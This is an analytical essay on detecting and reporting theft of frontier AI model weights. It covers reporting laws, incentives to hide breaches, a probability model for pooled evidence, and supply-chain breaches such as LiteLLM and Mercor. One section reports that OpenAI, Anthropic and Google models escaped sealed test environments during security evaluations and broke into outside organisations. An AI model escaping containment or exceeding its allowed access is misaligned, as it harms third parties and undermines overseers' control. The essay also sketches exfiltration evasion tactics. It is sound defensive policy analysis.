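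| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Probably on a similar condition | 72 hours | State financial regulator |
| US securities rule of 2023 | When a listed company judges the theft material to investors | Four business days after that judgment | The public |
| EU code of practice | When it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |

California's law, in force since January 2026, counts unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident only where this "results in death or bodily injury". If spies copied a model and only studied it in secret, the theft would not meet that condition. The developer could discover the theft, fix the weakness and lawfully not report it to the state. If the thieves later used the model to hurt someone, the developer might have to report the theft, but it would first have to learn that its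 model was involved.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader test, which covered stolen weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, but the short deadline matters little if the most likely kind of theft isn't reportable.

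The securities rule requires companies to disclose breaches that are important to investors, even if the breach harmed no one. It applies to companies with publicly traded shares, such as Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but not to privately held developers. A large technology company might also decide that losing one model would not affect its finances enough to require disclosure. The Attorney General can delay disclosure to protect national security or public safety, and might well do so if a foreign government had stolen the weights. When a company discloses a breach, it can leave out technical details if publishing them would hinder its response. Other developers would then know about the breach but might not know what to search for in their own systems.

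The European code comes closest to requiring developers to report an undisclosed theft, because it lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. But a developer might argue that a theft is not a serious incident until it leads to harm, since the EU's AI Act defines such incidents by harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

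State data breach laws would rarely force a developer to disclose the theft of model weights, because they require companies to notify people whose personal information was stolen, and weights are not ordinarily personal information. OpenAI applied a similar test in 2023, when it kept a breach quiet because the hacker had not taken customers' data. If the same breach happened now, the laws in the table would probably still allow a privately held developer to keep it quiet, since the hacker took no weights and injured nobody.

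### Whether officials can warn other developers

California's officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include other developers. A federal agency that received a report could issue its own warning, but it would first have to make another decision about secrecy. From 2027, California must also publish an annual summary that combines the reports and leaves out identifying details. The summary will probably arrive too late and be too general to help anyone search logs.

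The EU's AI Office must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It could perhaps ask another developer to look for a particular server without naming the victim, but the code has no procedure for this.

The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 offers a better model. It requires certain organisations to report serious incidents to CISA, and directs the agency to share anonymised indicators from those reports with others. Whether it covers a given frontier developer depends largely on whether the developer counts as part of an existing critical infrastructure sector, such as information technology.

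### The dispute over compulsory reports

The Frontier Model Forum opposes any rule under which sharing information would trigger a duty to report, partly because companies that fear penalties or lawsuits will withhold information. It also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, because a company may have to describe a breach before it understands the cause. A vague definition of what must be reported can leave officials with too many minor incidents to review, and the authority that receives a report may not have the staff to act on it.

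The 2015 law already addresses part of the Forum's concern. It prevents state and local governments from using shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activity, though they may use them to inform new security rules. It also leaves other legal duties to report in place, so a developer that is required to report a theft must still do so even if it has already shared the evidence with its rivals.

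The main argument for requiring developers to share threat information is that voluntary sharing fails in the cases that matter most. OpenAI had legal protection in 2023 and still told no one outside the company about its breach. In Gordon and colleagues' economic model, companies share nothing even when sharing is safe and free. With a legal duty to share, security staff would also not have to argue with colleagues who want to stay silent.

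The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require some organisations, such as security companies, cloud providers and critical infrastructure companies, to share threat information under the 2015 law. A duty on cloud providers could cover a theft from a developer that rented their machines, even if the developer preferred to keep quiet, but not a theft from machines that the developer owned and monitored alone.

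Congress could reconcile the two positions by making the discovery of a theft trigger the report, regardless of whether the developer had told its rivals. Developers would then have the same reporting duty whether they joined the Forum's exchange or stayed out. An early report could contain just the indicators, with the cause and the losses to follow, much as Kevin Mandia proposed after SolarWinds.

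A developer that faces no legal consequences for a breach may be more willing to admit it, but has less reason to prevent it. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* to a Senate proposal that would limit major technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them. The 2015 law's narrower approach, which protects information sharing but still allows lawsuits over the breach itself, seems easier to justify.

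### Customers, investors, contracts and rivals

A developer may have strong commercial reasons to stay silent even when its lawyers see no obstacle to sharing. Businesses give AI developers confidential documents and let the developers' models work inside private systems. If customers learned that an intruder had reached a developer's model weights, which are normally among its best-guarded files, they would wonder what else the intruder had reached. The service providers breached in the Cloud Hopper campaign feared the same reaction when they withheld information from their clients.

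A developer about to raise money would be especially reluctant to announce that its model weights had been stolen. Investors pay for a lead over competitors, and a thief who runs a copy of the model can skip much of the work that created that lead. But silence is also risky, because rules against misleading investors apply to private sales of shares too. An executive who knew of the theft but told investors that the weights were secure could face a fraud claim.

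Government contracts can give a developer reason to stay silent about a breach or to report it. An agency might hesitate to give sensitive work to a company that spies had recently breached. But American defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours if those incidents affect systems or information covered by their contracts. A theft from an unrelated research network could fall outside that duty. The government also cannot use the 2015 law to make a contract conditional on a company sharing indicators.

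Rivals could use news of a developer's breach to win over its customers or recruit its worried staff. The Forum's agreement forbids this, but a competitor's executives would still know about the breach. Withholding the victim's name offers little protection because there are so few developers.

Disclosure is easier for a company that can present it as a service to others. On 12 January 2024 Microsoft discovered that Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds attack, had stolen emails from its executives and security staff. It announced the breach a week later, although it had found no material effect on its business. By 25 January it had published the group's methods and reported that its investigation had revealed attacks on other organisations, which it was notifying. Microsoft had telemetry from many customers and a security business whose reputation depended partly on its response,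 while a developer that sells only AI models has less of both.

OpenAI was also much quicker to disclose a breach in November 2025, after an attacker stole names, email addresses and other details of some of its business users from Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach within two days. The attacker had never entered OpenAI's own systems, so the company could warn its customers without admitting that its own defences had failed.

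The French developer Mistral acknowledged a leak of model weights in January 2024. An anonymous user had posted a model online, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a private Mistral model. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Anyone could download the copy by then, so Mistral had little reason to hide the leak. If a spy service stole a model and kept its copy private, the developer could stay silent.

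## Whether pooled evidence would reveal the theft of model weights

If a spy service secretly copies a developer's model weights, the developer may find out only because another victim catches the same intruder. The chance of that depends heavily on how many victims the intruder has.

### The odds with few victims

Suppose an intruder has broken into k organisations, and one of them, developer B, has noticed nothing. Let d be the probability that any other victim detects the intruder. Let s be the probability that a victim that has detected the intruder shares its evidence while B still has its old logs, and m the probability that this evidence matches something in those logs. Each other victim then alerts B with probability d × s × m, or dsm for short. The probability that all k − 1 of them fail to alert B is (1 − dsm)^(k−1), so B's chance of learning of the breach this way is:

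1 − (1 − dsm)^(k−1)

Nobody has published measurements of d, s or m for frontier developers, so the values here are invented. Suppose one victim in ten detects the intruder, half of those share their evidence in time, and half of the shared evidence matches. Each victim other than B then has a 2.5 percent chance of alerting B. A match is much less likely if the intruder uses separate servers for each victim, so the table's third column lowers m to 0.05. The last column is explained below.

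| Victims (k) | m = 0.5 | m = 0.05 | m = 0.5, but no victim can detect half of all intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 6 | 12% | 1% | 6% |
| 100 | 92% | 22% | 46% |

If there is only one victim, pooled evidence has no chance of revealing the theft, however willing the other developers are to share. This matters because a thief who wants a leading model needs to steal only one. But an organisation that blocked the intruder may also hold useful evidence, as Palo Alto Networks did in the SolarWinds case, so k, the number of victims, can include organisations where the attack failed.

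If every victim that detected the intruder shared its evidence in time, and the evidence always matched, B's chance of being alerted in a group of six would still be only 41 percent, because more than half the time none of the other five would have detected anything. For B to have an even chance, each of the other five would need about a 13 percent chance of alerting it. They would come close to that if they detected half of all intruders instead of a tenth, with s and m still at 0.5.

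A 12 percent chance would still be useful. If B has a 10 percent chance of detecting the intruder by itself, evidence from the other five raises its total chance to about 21 percent.

The formula treats each victim's chance of success as independent of the others', which is probably too optimistic. Frontier developers buy chips from a few makers and use much of the same open-source software, so they may have the same blind spots. Suppose half of all intruders hide in AI server-management software that no developer monitors. Every figure is then halved, as in the last column, and B's chance cannot exceed 50 percent however many victims there are.

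Matches may not be independent either. An average of m = 0.5 could mean that half of all intruders use the same server against every victim and the other half never reuse anything. B's chance would then be 50 percent instead of 92 with 100 victims, and 11 percent instead of 12 with six.

### Traces that two developers might share

A thief has to get into a developer's network, find the weights and copy them out. Another developer could recognise traces of any of these steps.

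The thief might get in through a supplier that both developers use. The supplier's name would then be enough to start a search, as Orion's was in 2020. Or a spy posing as a recruiter might contact engineers at several developers under the same false name. Security staff could discover this by asking colleagues and searching old emails, without records from the machines that hold the weights. Once inside, the thief might use the same program at each developer to find large model files and split them into smaller pieces.

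Copying the weights out may leave the clearest trace, because the files are so large. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, and sending it at a megabyte per second would take more than 11 days. If two developers' weights went to the same server, its address could reveal both thefts. If they went to different servers, the second developer could still search for large transfers to any destination it had no reason to use.

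Monitoring of this kind can work quickly. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute noticed on 28 July 2026 that one of its tests of OpenAI's models had gone wrong, because its monitoring had picked up unusual data transfers. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. A developer would find unusual transfers harder to spot, because it constantly sends answers to customers and may move large files between data centres. A thief could also make the theft harder to detect by sending the weights slowly, in pieces, to several servers.

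Some thefts would leave nothing for another developer to match against its own records. An employee who copies weights to a portable drive uses a valid password and contacts no control server. Other developers could help only if a spy had recruited the employee and had also approached their staff. Evidence of how the thief uses the copy would not help either. The thief can run it on private computers, and any answers that became public would point to the developer that trained the model, not to other victims.

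*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribing staff and getting physical access to machines. A single spy service could steal from two developers using a different method for each, and leave no trace in common.

### Breaches at shared suppliers

Three recent breaches at companies that supply AI developers give some idea of how fast warnings spread. No one is known to have stolen model weights in any of them.

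The simplest case is Mixpanel, the analytics company whose breach OpenAI disclosed in November 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the attackers got in by sending a fraudulent text message and that Mixpanel detected them on 8 November. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives the date as 9 November. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI did not learn exactly what the attackers had taken until 25 November. That was about 16 days after Mixpanel detected them, well within the 90 days for which many companies keep logs. Mixpanel could warn OpenAI without matching any indicators because it knew whose data was in the stolen file.

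The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 affected far more companies. LiteLLM is a free software library that connects programs to AI services, and developers download it millions of times a day. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that attackers stole the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM by tampering with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used. The attackers released the first malicious version at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. PyPI, the public registry that distributes such libraries, blocked the malicious versions after about 40 minutes.

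A user gave the first warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the malware started extra copies of itself until it crashed one of the company's machines. An engineer investigated, and FutureSearch reported the problem to PyPI and LiteLLM's maintainers. A bug in the malware caused the crash. If the attackers had tested it better, it might have gone on collecting passwords and cloud keys for much longer.

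With enough victims, at least one is likely to notice the malware by luck. If each of 2,500 victims has a one in a thousand chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. With six victims, the chance is 0.6 percent.

The malware also left evidence that was easy to match. The version FutureSearch examined sent stolen data to a single domain, written into the program, that imitated LiteLLM's name. FutureSearch published the domain and the names of the files the malware left behind, so anyone could search for them. By 26 March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also listed indicators and offered scripts for finding the malicious versions. But the supplier was not a reliable source of warnings at first. On the day of the attack, someone using the owner's account closed the public discussion of the problem, and hundreds of bots filled it with junk. FutureSearch concluded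 that the attackers had very likely taken over the account.

One of the victims was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. On 2 April, nine days after the malicious release, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. The extortion gang Lapsus$ had claimed to have Mercor's data. According to unconfirmed reports, the data included information about customers' secret AI projects. Mercor has not said publicly when it warned the developers, but they knew by 4 April, when *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating.

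Many other victims may have learned much later that they were affected. On 12 August CloudSEK (2026), a security company, announced that it had identified more than 2,500 organisations that the attack might have affected. Infostealers, a security site, examined 153 gigabytes of the stolen data and counted nearly 2,500, including Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Being included in these counts doesn't mean that attackers reached an organisation's important systems, let alone any model weights. But if an organisation kept logs for only 90 days and first learned in August that it might be a victim, its records of the attack would have been gone since June.

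Suppliers also have a reason to keep quiet about breaches, since they can lose customers over them. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after its breach, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) quotes a July headline describing Mercor's breach as having "cost it Meta". Mercor was by then still negotiating to double its valuation to $20 billion, but a smaller supplier with one or two large customers might not survive losing one.

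### How one developer's disclosure helped others

In July 2026, a disclosure by OpenAI led Anthropic to discover that its own AI models had broken into outside organisations during security tests. OpenAI's models had done the same. Nobody stole any weights, but the episode is the best public example of one frontier developer's evidence exposing a problem at another.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, according to Lawfare, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models, which had escaped from a closed test environment. Each company held part of the evidence. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face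 had already done so.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July staff began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for any in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

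All three incidents involved test environments run by Irregular, a company that also tested models for other leading developers. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. OpenAI's disclosure had helped Anthropic, whose discovery probably helped OpenAI find another of its own incidents.

This took eight days in all, which is encouraging. Anthropic also had no address or file to search for, so it had to look for a type of behaviour, which is usually much harder. But the search was possible because Anthropic had kept a detailed record of everything Claude did in the tests, including its written reasoning. A human intruder leaves no such record and may delete what logs there are. OpenAI also had less to lose by speaking up than the victim of a secret theft would, because Hugging Face had already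 made the attack public.

Irregular and Google were less open about other parts of the episode. On 7 August, Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected any more of its clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). It had affected Google, whose Gemini model had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular had notified the developers concerned in late July, but that Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had found out. Google had thought it did not need to disclose them publicly, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

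Irregular could warn its clients privately, so they did not need Google's announcement. A developer that used a different testing company had to rely on what the others published. A shared supplier can therefore warn its own customers quickly, but it doesn't help anyone else.

### Adding cloud hosts and suppliers to the pool

Frontier developers could improve their chances of discovering a theft by comparing evidence with companies outside their group, but only those with relevant evidence would help. If 94 more companies joined the six developers but the intruder had attacked only one of the newcomers, k would rise from six to seven and B's chance from 12 to 14 percent.

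A company that can observe several developers' systems would be more valuable. Suppose a cloud host has a 20 percent chance of noticing the intruder in B's account and warning B in time, independent of whether another victim warns B. B's chance of learning of the breach from someone else then rises from 12 to 30 percent. If B is the only developer attacked, there is no evidence from other victims, but the host still raises that chance from zero to 20 percent.

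Some of the Frontier Model Forum's members can already compare evidence across customers because they run cloud services. Microsoft's cloud hosts OpenAI's models, and Amazon's and Google's clouds host Anthropic's. The cloud companies' staff could check whether an address or stolen key had appeared in several customers' accounts, as Microsoft did after the theft of its signing key. They may also see large amounts of data leaving a customer's storage.

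A host would still need the developer's help to interpret these records. It might see that an account had read a terabyte of files but not know whether an engineer was moving a model to another data centre. Contracts and encryption may limit what the host can examine, and a developer may not want a host that competes with it to look closely at how it stores its best model. Developers that train on their own machines would benefit less. Relying on a host could also leave some thefts undetected, because someone who broke into the host might be able to reach several developers' weights and alter the records that would reveal the theft. In Cloud Hopper, hacked service providers often didn't warn their clients.

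Chip makers see less of a developer's daily activity, but they write some of the software that controls AI hardware. If one customer found a tampered version, the maker could help other customers check their copies. Data contractors such as Mercor don't normally hold weights, but they may notice spies asking about a developer's staff or projects. Software suppliers can alert thousands of users at once, as LiteLLM did.

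These companies do not all need to join a single group. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that security experts from other fields can provide insights that individual developers lack, and it plans to explore sharing with governments. A cloud host could receive an address to search for without receiving the Forum's jailbreaks or the victim's account of how the theft happened.

### Reasons for optimism and doubt

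The optimistic case is that a spy service interested in one frontier developer will probably be interested in others, and that developers share many suppliers. The Forum has only six members, so its staff could phone all of them in an afternoon. AI may help too, by raising both d and m. Meserole told Congress that AI agents can already help analyse large volumes of security data, pick out suspicious patterns and quickly write rules for detecting new methods of attack.

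Pooled evidence might not reveal a theft, because a spy service that knows developers compare evidence can use different servers, tools and routes for each of them, or steal from only one. The extra work may be worthwhile because a leading model is so valuable. Nevo and colleagues concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would require much more investment. Developers that cannot keep such an intruder out may also struggle to detect it, and a low d limits what sharing can achieve. If the thief used AI to write new malware for every victim, m would fall as well.

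On present evidence, pooling probably has a good chance of exposing a careless thief who attacks many AI companies through a common supplier, but a poor chance of exposing a careful one who steals from a single developer. The recent supplier breaches mostly resemble the careless case. Public evidence cannot show how common careful thefts are, because successful ones would still be secret.

### Testing the estimates

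Developers could measure d by hiring a team of hackers to break into their networks and copy out a dummy file as large as a set of weights, without warning the staff who watch for intruders. The team could use the same servers and tools at every developer in half the tests, and different ones at each developer in the other half. Comparing the two halves would give an estimate of how much m depends on the intruder's care.

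One test at each of the six developers would not be enough. If none of them noticed, d could still be as high as 39 percent, because a group with that detection rate would miss all six break-ins about one time in twenty. If the team ran five tests at each developer and nobody noticed any of the 30, d would probably be below 10 percent, assuming the tests were independent.

An exercise is less suited to measuring s, because executives know they will not lose customers or investors by admitting a pretend theft, so real incidents would be more informative. The Forum could publish combined yearly figures for all its members, including how many intrusions they found, how many they reported to one another, how long reporting took, how many members searched their logs, and how many found a match. An outside auditor would need to compare the reports with each company's private list of incidents,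 since the Forum cannot count intrusions that its members don't mention.

A much easier check would be to ask every developer whether it can still search its records from 24 March 2026 for the domain that the LiteLLM malware used. Those records were more than eight months old on 5 December 2026, but Cloud Hopper, SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon all went undetected for at least that long. A developer that no longer has those records could not use another victim's evidence to detect a theft that happened that day.
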